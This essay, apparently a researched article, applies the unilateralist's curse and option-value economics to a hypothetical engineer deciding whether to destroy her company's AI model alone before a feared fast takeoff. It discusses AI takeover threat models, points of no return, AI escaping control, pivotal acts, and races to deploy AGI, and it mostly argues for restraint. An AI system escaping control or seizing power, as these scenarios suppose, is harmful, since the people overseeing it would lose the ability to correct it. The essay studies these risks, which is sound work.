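# Does waiting lose its value when AI takeoff seems imminent?

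## The unilateralist's curse, takeoff and the value of waiting

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in decision theory and ethics that arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone. A harmful action becomes too likely, because only one person has to misjudge it for it to happen. The usual advice is to consult others before acting alone, or to hold back in some other way. This advice is harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because some people expect humans to lose influence over the technology so soon that consultation could use up the remaining time.

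Suppose an engineer at a company that trains advanced AI models believes, from what she has seen of the newest one, that in about three months AI will be improving itself faster than anyone can follow, and that people will then be unable to correct it. She and three colleagues each have credentials that would let them destroy the model and its backups. She thinks destroying it would do good on balance, since it might give the world an extra year. But she knows she might be wrong, because a less careful rival could take the lead or the danger could be smaller than she thinks. She could raise the matter with her colleagues, the board or a regulator, but that would take weeks, and the company might well revoke her access as soon as she did.

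The engineer is invented, but people in the field hold beliefs like hers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of forecasts from November 2026, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano responded by calling for a pause, which developers or governments would carry out together, whereas the engineer is considering acting alone.

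### A model of the curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call her position a unilateralist situation, meaning that any one of several parties can bring about an outcome that affects all of them, whatever the others think. In their model, each of N parties can carry out the same act, which has a true value V for the common good. V can be positive or negative, and nobody knows it. Each party's estimate equals V plus an independent random error. Each party wants only what is best for everyone, so it acts if its estimate is above zero and refrains otherwise.

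Suppose that V is negative, so that the act would do harm. A single party then goes wrong only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The probability that one party goes wrong is

p = 1 − F(−V).

For the act to stay undone, all N parties must refrain, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

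P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

The table applies the formula to normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column gives the corresponding chance for an act that would do good.

| Number of parties | Chance that someone acts, V = −2 | V = −1 | V = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 29.2% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 49.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 20.6% | 82.2% | over 99.9% |
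| 20 | 36.9% | 96.8% | over 99.9% |

If the true value is −1, four parties are enough to raise the chance of a harmful act to about a half, although each alone would make the mistake less than one time in six. If the engineer and her three colleagues fit the model, there is about an even chance that one of them will destroy the company's AI even when doing so would be a mistake of this size. Extra parties help when an act would do good, since someone is almost certain to see its merit, but they make action more likely in either case.

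The group is biased towards action even though nobody in the model is selfish or reckless and no party's estimate leans that way. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on majority judgement, by which the average opinion of a group of reasonably competent people gets closer to the truth as the group grows. In their model the highest estimate decides, and it gets further from the truth as the group grows. Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many other people could have done. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

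The problem is most severe when nobody can undo the act. A milder form remains when somebody can, because undoing it takes money and effort and the harm may come first. The reverse problem arises when something needs everyone's cooperation. Any one party can then block it, so the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome. This can happen with a treaty that every signatory must ratify, or with a United Nations Security Council resolution, which any of five states can veto.

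The figure depends heavily on the engineers' errors being independent. If all four formed their view from the same alarming memo and made the same mistake about it, they would behave like one party, and the figure would fall back towards 15.9%. That drop is only partly reassuring, because they could not correct a shared mistake by comparing notes.

### The winner's curse and the principle of conformity

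Auction theorists already knew this structure as the winner's curse. If several firms bid for an oil field of uncertain size and the firm with the highest estimate wins, it has probably overestimated the field and paid too much, even if the estimates are right on average. With four estimates and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by about one unit on average. This is also why the chance in the table reaches a half at four parties when the true value is −1, because an overestimate of one unit is just enough to make such an act look harmless.

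Experienced bidders respond by bidding below their own estimates. They ask what the field is likely to be worth given that their estimate is the highest, and they offer no more than that. Someone in a unilateralist situation can reason similarly about the decisive case, in which no other party would act. Her choice affects the outcome only in that case, where everyone else has considered the question and decided against acting.

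Bostrom and colleagues build their proposal on this. Under what they call the principle of conformity, a party that acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should make itself less likely to act alone (or to spoil what others are doing), by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone followed the rule. They describe three families of remedy by which a party could comply:

- Sharing information. The parties pool their data and reasoning in the hope that the disagreement goes away.
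- Correcting one's own estimate. Each party lowers its estimate to allow for the decisive case, much as a bidder shades a bid.
- Deferring in action. Each party keeps its opinion but leaves the decision to a law, a custom, a majority vote or some other procedure. Their slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

Bostrom and colleagues raise an obvious historical objection to the principle themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with the same clearance presumably thought a leak would do no good, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that the curse may have been a useful counterweight in periods when people deferred heavily to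 authority. They claim only a *prima facie* case for conformity, strongest where nothing else holds people back from acting alone. It is debatable whether this describes an AI company, since employees who act alone there risk their jobs and perhaps prosecution.

### Option value

The curse arises from the number of people who can act. Economists have a separate argument for delay that applies even to someone acting alone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that an owner can develop now or later but can never restore. As Hanemann describes this set-up in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), information about the consequences of development arrives over time, whatever the owner decides. Under those conditions, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting. *Investment Under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) treats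 business investment in a similar way, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the two approaches are formally equivalent.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a simple example. A firm can build a factory for $800, which it cannot recover. The factory will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

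If the firm builds today, the expected income is worth $1,100 and the project is worth $300, so it should go ahead by the ordinary rule of investment. Suppose instead it waits a year and builds only if the price rises. Half the time it then pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650 and gains $850, and half the time it builds nothing and loses nothing. The average gain is $425 a year from now, or $386 in today's money. Waiting is better by $86, even though the firm gives up a year of sales. This $86 is the option value of waiting, the expected gain from keeping a choice open and deciding later with better information.

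Two opposing amounts make up that figure. A firm that waited a year, learned nothing and built anyway would hold a project worth about $273 today, so bare delay costs it about $27. Seeing the new price before choosing is worth about $114, which more than pays for the delay. Fisher writes the value of the information in general form as

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ and B₁ are the later benefits without and with the irreversible step, and E stands for the average over what might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the right-hand term is the best that one can do by choosing before it. The difference is never negative. It is zero if no possible news would change the choice.

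The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as conditions for the argument. If nothing can resolve the uncertainty, delay gains nothing. So the engineer gains from waiting a few weeks only if she has a real chance of learning something that would change her mind, such as a test result or what a colleague knows about what the nearest rival would do.

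Waiting is also valuable only if the choice will still be available afterward. Pindyck points out that a firm that can invest only today or never should invest today, because $300 is better than nothing and it has no option to preserve. His examples are a mineral lease about to expire and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. The shorter the possible delay and the greater the loss from it, the less irreversibility counts against acting. Waiting may also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but the climate damage from not spending it may be permanent too. The engineer can't restore a model after destroying every copy, but if she is right about the next three months, nobody could reverse the result of leaving it alone either.

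### Takeoff, and what it means for it to be near

In writing on AI, takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches human experts to AI far beyond them. It is fast if it takes months or less. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses milestones that can serve as rough markers of takeoff, including the full automation of coding and, at the far end, superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

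People who expect a fast takeoff point to a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the research yields better systems, and those systems do still more of it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "intelligence explosion" for a loop strong enough to compress years of progress into months or less. The central estimates they cite imply that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. They call the evidence preliminary and discuss several things that could stop the loop, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

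Takeoff is imminent if people expect it soon, and sudden if it comes with little warning. It can be one without being the other, though writers often treat the two as the same.

Suppose first that every large developer publishes monthly figures on how much of its research AI does. The share climbs steadily, and most observers come to agree that takeoff will begin next spring. Takeoff is then imminent but hardly sudden. OpenAI has already released a similar figure. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's statement that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour, and that it hoped to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

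Suppose progress has stalled and nearly everyone expects takeoff to be twenty years away. In the eighth year, a small team discovers a training method that works on the machines it already has, and within two weeks its system has surpassed human experts. This takeoff is sudden, but nobody would have called it imminent the day before.

OpenAI drew a related grid in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, could arrive soon or far in the future, and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Many at the company thought it would be safest if AGI came soon and takeoff was slow, partly because they expected coordination to be easier. Takeoff speed is not the same as warning, since a fast takeoff could follow years of clear signs. But both grids show the engineer that a date alone does not settle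 how much time there will be to respond. If she expects takeoff soon but also expects plain signs before it, she could wait for the signs, so her case for acting today requires both a near date and little further warning.

The engineer cares most directly about the window, the period in which a given act could still change the outcome. It may close before takeoff has any visible effects. Mowshowitz separates the time until a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer alter the course of events, from the time until AI systems are openly in charge. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, quotes the warning by Chan and colleagues that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". Each act has its own window. The engineer's closes when the company copies the model to a site she cannot reach or cancels her credentials,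 and either could happen weeks before any takeoff. Work on a licensing law probably has to start earlier, because legislators need months to pass a law and officials need longer to enforce it.

### The apparent conflict

The remedies for the curse seem to take time. Bostrom and colleagues say that communication is often "costly and time-consuming", and that disagreement often survives a full exchange of facts and arguments. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add that the parties may not know of each other's existence. One of their examples of successful deference is the moratorium that American microbiologists adopted on recombinant DNA research in mid-1974, while they worked out how to do it safely. The conference that produced the guidelines met at Asilomar in February 1975, more than half a year later, even though only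 one scientific field was involved and its members had already agreed to stop and talk.

The engineer believes she has three months at most. If a fair hearing of her case would take longer than that, she cannot wait for the result and still act on it. Waiting then seems to lose its option value, since better information is useless to her once the window has closed. Yet the deadline doesn't improve her judgement or that of her three colleagues, and the chance that one of the four will wrongly destroy the model is as high as before. Some of the remedies require no conversation, and how much is lost by waiting depends on how likely the window is to close in the meantime. But if she accepts her own belief about the deadline, asking others seems to mean giving up the chance to act, while acting at once leaves the outcome to whichever of the four has the most favourable estimate of acting.

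## The case that delay gives up the only chance to act

The engineer could set out her case for acting alone as five premises:

1. Takeoff is near.
2. It will be sudden, so no later warning will leave time to respond.
3. After it, nothing that people do will change the outcome.
4. Consulting others would take longer than the time that remains.
5. The act would do more good than harm.

She concludes that she should act now, without consulting anyone.

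The conclusion depends on all five premises. Without the first two, she could take her time consulting others or wait for clearer signs. If people could still correct AI after takeoff, waiting would give up only one of several chances. If her colleagues could hear her out in the time left, she could ask them and then act. And if the act would do harm, the fact that this was her last chance would not justify it. If she gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. She might still act on those odds if the stakes were high enough, but she could not confidently say that this was her only chance.

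### Near and sudden

The first premise gained support in November 2026, when METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on how far AI was automating research inside Anthropic. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) takes the report as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, and suggests a median date in early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, had warned in September that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (quoted in the newsletter Quoth the Raven's *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI*, 2026). Mowshowitz is more cautious, putting the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and calling it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control that year.

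All of these forecasts are longer than the engineer's three months, and even Christiano's range starts at six. Her deadline must therefore rest on what she has seen inside her own company.

The second premise rests mainly on the feedback loop in AI research. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a great deal, which would make any warning hard to interpret. People disagree about how much depends on this premise. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody should build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. One commenter objected that its case "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds", and distinguished it from the weaker claim that AI is extremely dangerous and human survival uncertain. Someone could accept the weaker claim and still think there was time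 to talk.

### Losing influence before takeover

The third premise places the deadline at takeoff, but people could lose their influence much earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, makes this point in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). For planning, he argues, the date that matters is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. He gives three examples:

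- A developer has a superhuman AI under containment, but nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue what people intend). Other developers will soon release their own versions, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. AI might need years to conquer the world, but the outcome is already settled.
- Fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy. They improve faster than safety methods do, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
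- AI is unimpressive except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no company or government will take the risk seriously.

If Kokotajlo is right, the engineer cannot treat the absence of visible trouble as a sign that she has time. But she also has a new reason to doubt that acting would help, because it may already be too late, and she would then destroy the model and gain nothing.

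A commenter on the post objected that a point of no return depends on what someone is able to do, just as whether it is too late to catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had defined the date by the influence of a particular group. He had also allowed that this influence might decline gradually over several years. In that case there is no last day to act, and the engineer would lose only a little influence by consulting for two weeks. Another commenter thought waiting could also help, since people are now trying to shape outcomes they can't see: "Tomorrow you will know more, and be able to do more."

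### Too slow to ask, and worth doing

The best-known support for the fourth premise concerns governments. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes and criticizes two writers. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful", because "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Hunter Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that with AGI "making it and 'firing' it are the same action". On this view, a country that held back would have no chance to retaliate.

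These are serious reasons to doubt that rival states would reach an agreement quickly, but they give the engineer little reason to doubt that three colleagues could answer her within a week. Jurkovic accepts a deadline of 6 to 12 months for slowing development but still recommends persuasion: advocacy inside AI companies, lobbying in California and, after a sufficiently serious incident, lobbying in Washington.

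The most ambitious support for the fifth premise comes from the idea of a pivotal act, a single act that would end the danger of others building uncontrolled AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI safety usually imagined someone using powerful AI to perform it. They reasoned that even if a careful developer builds AI it can control, less careful developers will soon reach the same capability, and the world is not safe if even one of them fails to control it. On this reasoning, if no government will stop those developers, whoever is ahead must perform a pivotal act before losing the lead.

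Scott Alexander describes a related plan in *Against SURA* (2026). Until about 2023, he recalls, the conventional wisdom among people working on AI safety was that a global pause was unlikely and that they would have to rely on safety-minded companies. These companies would use their lead for alignment research, then release a hopefully aligned superintelligence "at the last possible moment" before their rivals. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a pause in time. Whether any one party could carry out such an act is a separate question. This reasoning adds a rival to the engineer's argument, and the rival's actions could end the chance to act before takeoff does.

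### How shared ruin drops out of a race

Economists call it preemption when someone acts early so that a rival does not act first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the idea to AI. Two rivals can each deploy AGI at a cost C. The probability that it is safe is π, and this rises with the time spent on safety research:

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where τ is the time spent and λ is the speed at which the research makes progress. AGI deployed with no safety research at all is almost certain to go wrong. If the AGI is safe, it yields a gain G. The follower gets a share s of this, and the leader keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, both rivals suffer a loss D. The expected payoffs of leading and following are

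L = (1 − s)πG − (1 − π)D − C,

F = sπG − (1 − π)D.

Each rival would sooner lead than follow if L is greater than F. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels. As long as s is below one half, leading is better whenever

G > C / [(1 − 2s)π].

This condition does not depend on the size of the disaster. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a winner-takes-all race (s = 0) in which G is 100, C is 10 and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe.

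| | D = 0 | D = 1,000 | D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from leading | 70 | −130 | −1,930 |
| Payoff from following | 0 | −200 | −2,000 |
| Advantage of leading | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Payoff if nobody deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a loss of 1,000, a developer that considered deployment apart from the race would need a gain of at least 262.5 to break even. In the race, it would want to lead for any gain above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these gains the "suicide region" because developers in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region widens as the possible disaster grows. A planner who counted both rivals' losses would require a gain of 512.5.

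Tan contrasts the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds its fire can survive as long as its enemy does the same, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. But a developer that holds back from deploying AGI still suffers the disaster if the leading developer fails.

Tan's result depends heavily on his decision to compare only leading with following. Once the loss from disaster reaches 1,000, in the bottom row of the table, both rivals do best if nobody deploys. Tan defends his comparison by saying that he is describing a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to accelerate by default. He also does not try to value the option to wait, and derives his thresholds from the payoffs at the moment of deployment. The model therefore explains why rivals who are sure of each other's intentions would rush, but it does not establish that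 waiting has no value for someone who is unsure.

### Does an altruist lose by coming second?

Tan's rivals each want the prize for themselves. In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the curse, the parties want what is best for everyone, and the act is equally valuable whoever carries it out. If a colleague destroys the model an hour before the engineer would have, the engineer loses nothing, because she gets the outcome she wanted and avoids the legal risk.

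The same holds in Tan's race if an altruist values the gain equally wherever it lands. When a developer with safety level π deploys, the expected result for the world is πG − (1 − π)D − C, if D now stands for the world's whole loss. Subtract the result of the rival's deployment from the result of one's own, assuming equal costs, and what remains is

(π_self − π_rival)(G + D).

If both developers are equally careful, this is zero. Tan proposes treaties that would share the winner's gains, and an equal split would remove the incentive to go first. An altruist doesn't need a treaty for that, because she already counts a gain to the rival as a gain.

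She has a reason to hurry only if the rival would do it worse. Tan covers this case too, with a term called the "saviour premium":

D(π_self − π_rival).

Suppose, in the earlier example, that a developer puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 70%. With a loss of 1,000, the premium is 100, which is more than the whole expected prize of 80. The developer would prefer to go first even if safe AGI were worth nothing. Because the loss no longer cancels out, a worse possible disaster gives the developer a stronger reason to go first, so the people most afraid of AI may race the hardest.

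This reasoning has influential supporters, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei may be right about the difference between the possible winners, but each party estimates that difference for itself. If two rivals each believe that they are ten points safer than the other, at least one is mistaken, yet both have a reason to rush. The one that most overrates its own care has the strongest reason and will tend to go first, much as the most optimistic bidder wins an auction. This is the unilateralist's curse again, caused by errors about who is more trustworthy.

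Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar complaint about Alexander's plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares the plan to a domineering call for American acceleration and finds the two "functionally" almost identical. In both, people who consider themselves "the good guys" conclude that they should build a dangerous technology before the bad guys do. The comparison shows that sincerity is weak evidence for this conclusion, since the other side can be equally sincere, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is always wrong.

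If the engineer destroyed her company's model, its rival would take the lead. The saviour premium therefore favours leaving the model alone if she thinks the rival is less careful, and destroying it if she thinks her own company is. She needs to know which company is safer, and she can't infer that from her deadline.

### Races in which waiting survives

Waiting can keep its value in a race, even among selfish competitors. Tan reports that Weeds (2002) studied firms competing to develop a technology and found that enough uncertainty can outweigh the wish to be first, so both firms hold off. However, the leader's failure also harms firms that wait in Tan's race, but not in Weeds's, where each firm risks only its own investment.

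Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, gives a more general account of two firms that can each make one irreversible investment. The firms may rush to preempt each other in phases when both would gain by investing first. Because this rush destroys value, Steg also looks for ways to avoid it, and finds equilibria (sets of plans that neither firm would want to abandon alone) that may leave both firms better off.

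The threat of preemption can still discourage learning. In Bai's *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), two players can gather evidence before taking a risky step, and neither sees what the other is doing. Even if the evidence is free, a player who stops to gather it risks letting the other move first. Players who start out fairly optimistic may therefore choose at once, without learning anything, while more doubtful players may investigate for a while. But moving second is a loss here because of the reward for being first, so an altruist who does not mind who acts first does not have this reason to hurry.

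Two models of the AI race itself allow for restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. If the perceived downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins. In their model, one country always ends up with AGI, so restraint means building it more carefully.

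*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence at all. Let W be the value of winning the race, D the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the probability that it does. If the other side holds back, building yields

(1 − q)W − qD,

while holding back as well yields zero. Restraint is therefore better if q is greater than W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. If the other side builds, ruin is a risk either way and cancels, as in Tan's model, so building is better. Above the threshold there are two stable outcomes, one in which both sides build and one in which both refrain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each will choose it only if it trusts the other to do the same.

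Much of the disagreement with Tan is thus about whether the rival would hold back if it expected restraint in return. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm a race while the rival is still far behind, though it might also set off a final sprint once the rival gets close. The state of the rival's project and the rival's intentions are facts that the engineer will never learn if she acts at once.

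### Opposite acts from the same deadline

The first four premises describe a closing window but not what to do before it closes. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) uses the same form of argument to urge developers to build superintelligence now. The post argues that never developing it would be worse than running even a moderate risk of catastrophe. On this account, progress depends on the long-run improvement of computer chips and a huge but fragile wave of investment. A pause would break the momentum of the investment, and markets that had lost confidence might not restore it. wolajacy concludes that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress.

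The engineer and wolajacy both argue that delay may lose the only chance to act. The engineer would destroy the most advanced model before AI slips out of human control, while wolajacy would finish it before investors lose interest.

Wolajacy's point about investment is better evidence for a long delay in progress than for a permanent loss, since better chips would still bring some progress after investment ended. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, thinks the risk of not starting again for an extremely long time is low. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, also deny that the only options are to gamble on AI now or never have its benefits. They would consider it a tragedy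 if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, but they think rushing would destroy the benefits and kill everyone who hoped for them.

People who want to slow AI down also disagree about how to respond to the shortage of time. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause by a single company, which would resume training if others did not follow. Alexander wants careful companies to keep the option of staying ahead, and opposes the view that they are obliged to stop regardless of what their rivals do.

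The engineer's colleagues could accept her first four premises and still disagree about what to do. One might conclude that they must destroy the model this week, and another that the company must release it this week, before a careless rival releases a similar one. A short deadline makes it harmful to postpone the right act, but it also leaves less time to repair the wrong one. The colleagues would have to settle their disagreement on the fifth premise, and a closer deadline would not help them do that.

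## The case for restraint when there is no time to confer

The engineer's fourth premise was that consulting others would take longer than the time left. Even if she is right, this doesn't give her a reason to follow her own estimate, because Bostrom and colleagues describe ways to counter the unilateralist's curse that require no conversation and that one person can apply in an afternoon.

### Remedies that need no conversation

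She can demand more of an act before doing it alone. Suppose that the true value V of the act comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as do the errors in the parties' estimates. Each party acts only if its raw estimate, or reading, is above a shared threshold T. All N readings fall below T with probability F(T − V)ᴺ, so the average result for the world is

E[V × (1 − F(T − V)ᴺ)].

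Bostrom and colleagues look for the threshold that makes this as large as possible. If only one party can act, it should do so on any reading above 0. With two parties the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1, so the engineer and her three colleagues would each need a reading of at least 1 to act. They don't need to talk to each other, but each must know roughly how many others could act and must expect them to use the same threshold.

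She can also imagine a vote, and act only if she judges that most of the people able to act would be in favour. But a party with a reading of +1 and no other information about its colleagues should think it about 66% likely that any given one also has a reading above zero. It will therefore predict that they agree with it, and the rule will not restrain it at all. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people may overestimate how far others share their views, and say that the rule helps if the most optimistic parties realize that they are optimistic. If the engineer has heard her colleagues argue about such things before, she can predict their votes from better evidence than her own reading.

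Or she can keep to existing laws, customs and procedures, which takes no time once others have made them. Bostrom and colleagues class this with the remedies that depend on a good deal of communication, but only making the rules requires that. Their example is a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused, after some people feared that two published studies could help makers of biological weapons. An editor who later receives a worrying paper can follow the procedure without consulting the whole field. The remedy fails where no rule exists, as often happens between countries. If each country obeys only its own laws, the most optimistic country decides. Existing procedures may also be biased, and an engineer who distrusts her company's board is unlikely to trust its procedures.

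Even an arbitrary rule about who may act would help. Bostrom and colleagues consider letting only the tallest party decide, using its own judgement. Nobody would adopt this rule, and it would not protect against the tallest party's mistakes, but the decision would no longer automatically fall to whoever has the most favourable estimate.

The paper graphs several procedures for five parties and reports that the threshold and the tallest-decides rule do almost as well on average as procedures that require communication. The numbers below are not in the paper but follow from its assumptions, averaged over every possible true value. For five parties, the best threshold is about 1.13.

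| Procedure | Average result | Communication needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each party acts on any reading above 0 | 0.21 | None |
| The tallest party decides | 0.28 | None |
| Each party acts only on a reading above 1.13 | 0.33 | None |
| Majority vote | 0.35 | A vote |
| The parties pool their readings | 0.36 | Full |
| Everyone knows the true value | 0.40 | None |

Five parties who each act on their own reading get 0.15 less than they would by pooling their readings. Using a private threshold recovers about four-fifths of that loss without any communication. Real conversation can do more than average the readings, since a colleague may raise a consideration that nobody else had thought of. But in this model, most of the loss comes from ignoring the unilateralist's curse rather than from lacking time to talk.

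### What it would mean if nobody else acted

Looking at the decisive case from one party's position shows why the threshold is so high. Suppose the engineer has a fourth colleague with the same credentials, making five parties, and her own reading is +1. The numbers that follow are again calculated from the paper's assumptions, not printed in it. On her reading alone, she should expect the act to be worth +0.5, half the reading, because the reading is as likely to be off by a unit as the true value is to be a unit from zero. If she would otherwise lose the chance permanently, acting seems right.

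Her choice affects the outcome only if the other four hold back. Suppose that each of them would act on any reading above zero. If none of them acts, all four must have readings below zero, and she should take that into account. The probability of each possible true value v is then proportional to

e^(−(v − 0.5)²) × F(−v)⁴,

where the first factor represents her own evidence and the second is the chance that four independent readings all fall below zero. The average of this distribution is about −0.54, so in the decisive case she should expect the act to do harm.

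The two figures are consistent. Given her reading, there is about a 94% chance that at least one colleague would act anyway, and in those cases the act is worth +0.57 on average. In the remaining 6%, nobody else would act and it is worth −0.54. The overall average is +0.5, as she thought, but in nearly all the good cases the outcome would be the same without her.

A deadline cannot reverse this result. The closing risk is the probability that she loses the chance to act if she waits, but acting is worth −0.54 and holding back is worth 0, so she should hold back even if the window is certain to close tonight. The severity of a bad takeoff doesn't reverse the result either, because V is the difference between acting and not acting, and so already includes any disaster that the act might prevent. Making the stakes a thousand times larger also makes the expected harm of acting a thousand times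 larger.

Much depends, however, on how the others make up their minds.

| How the other four decide | Chance that none of them acts, if her reading is +1 | Value of acting in that case, reading +1 | Value of acting in that case, reading +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They act on any reading above 0 | 6% | −0.54 | −0.30 |
| They act only on a reading above 1.13 | 35% | −0.04 | +0.25 |
| They would never act, whatever they saw | 100% | +0.50 | +1.00 |

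If her colleagues are already cautious, their restraint is only weak evidence against acting, because it shows only that none of them had a very high reading. With a reading of +1, she should still hold back, though only just. With +2 she should act, and a short deadline would then be a good reason to act quickly. The principle of conformity therefore still allows someone with unusually strong evidence to act.

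If the engineer suspects that her colleagues will ignore the curse, she has more reason to heed it, because the readier they are to act, the more their restraint should worry her. If they act on any reading above zero, she would need a reading of about 3.3 for acting to do any good in the decisive case, and a party gets a reading that high only about one time in a hundred. She also gives up little by holding back, since one of her colleagues will probably act if the act is a good one.

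These results assume that everyone's evidence is equally reliable. If the engineer's errors were typically half the size of her colleagues', a reading of +1 would be worth about +0.10 in the decisive case, even with four colleagues who would act on any reading above zero. She might have such an advantage if she were the only one who had run the tests on the newest model. But most people who act alone believe their judgment is better than other people's, as do the rivals in Tan's race, who each trust only themselves with AGI.

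The calculation also treats the four refusals as independent, but if the colleagues share a mistake, their refusals provide little more evidence than one would. The normal distribution leaves out acts that probably do slight harm but have a small chance of enormous benefit. The calculation also assumes that the colleagues have considered the question. If they have not seen what she has seen, or are only afraid of losing their jobs, their inaction is no evidence that the act is a mistake.

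### If everyone reasons this way

Reasoning from the decisive case can seem to defeat itself. The engineer decides to hold back because her colleagues' inaction would be evidence against acting. Then she realizes that they can reason the same way. If they do, they would hold back whatever they had seen, so she would learn nothing from their inaction and may as well trust her own judgement. But they could also decide to trust their own judgement, and then their inaction would again be evidence against acting.

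When evidence varies by degree, a shared threshold resolves the circular reasoning, because each party's restraint then reveals something about its evidence, but not too much. When evidence comes in only two kinds, the parties need a different solution. In notes to the 2013 version of the paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each party sees a green or red light, which has a 75% chance of correctly indicating whether to act. If every party acts whenever it sees green, the group acts too often. The group does better if each party that sees green acts only with a certain probability, which should fall as the number of parties rises.

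To find this probability, suppose that the act is as likely to be good as bad, and that the benefit and harm would be equally large. The right probability leaves a party that sees green indifferent between acting and waiting, because the evidence against the act from nobody else having acted exactly offsets the evidence for it from the party's own green light. For fifteen parties, it is about 15%. A harmful act then goes ahead 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every party that sees green acts, but the group misses a good act 18% of the time.

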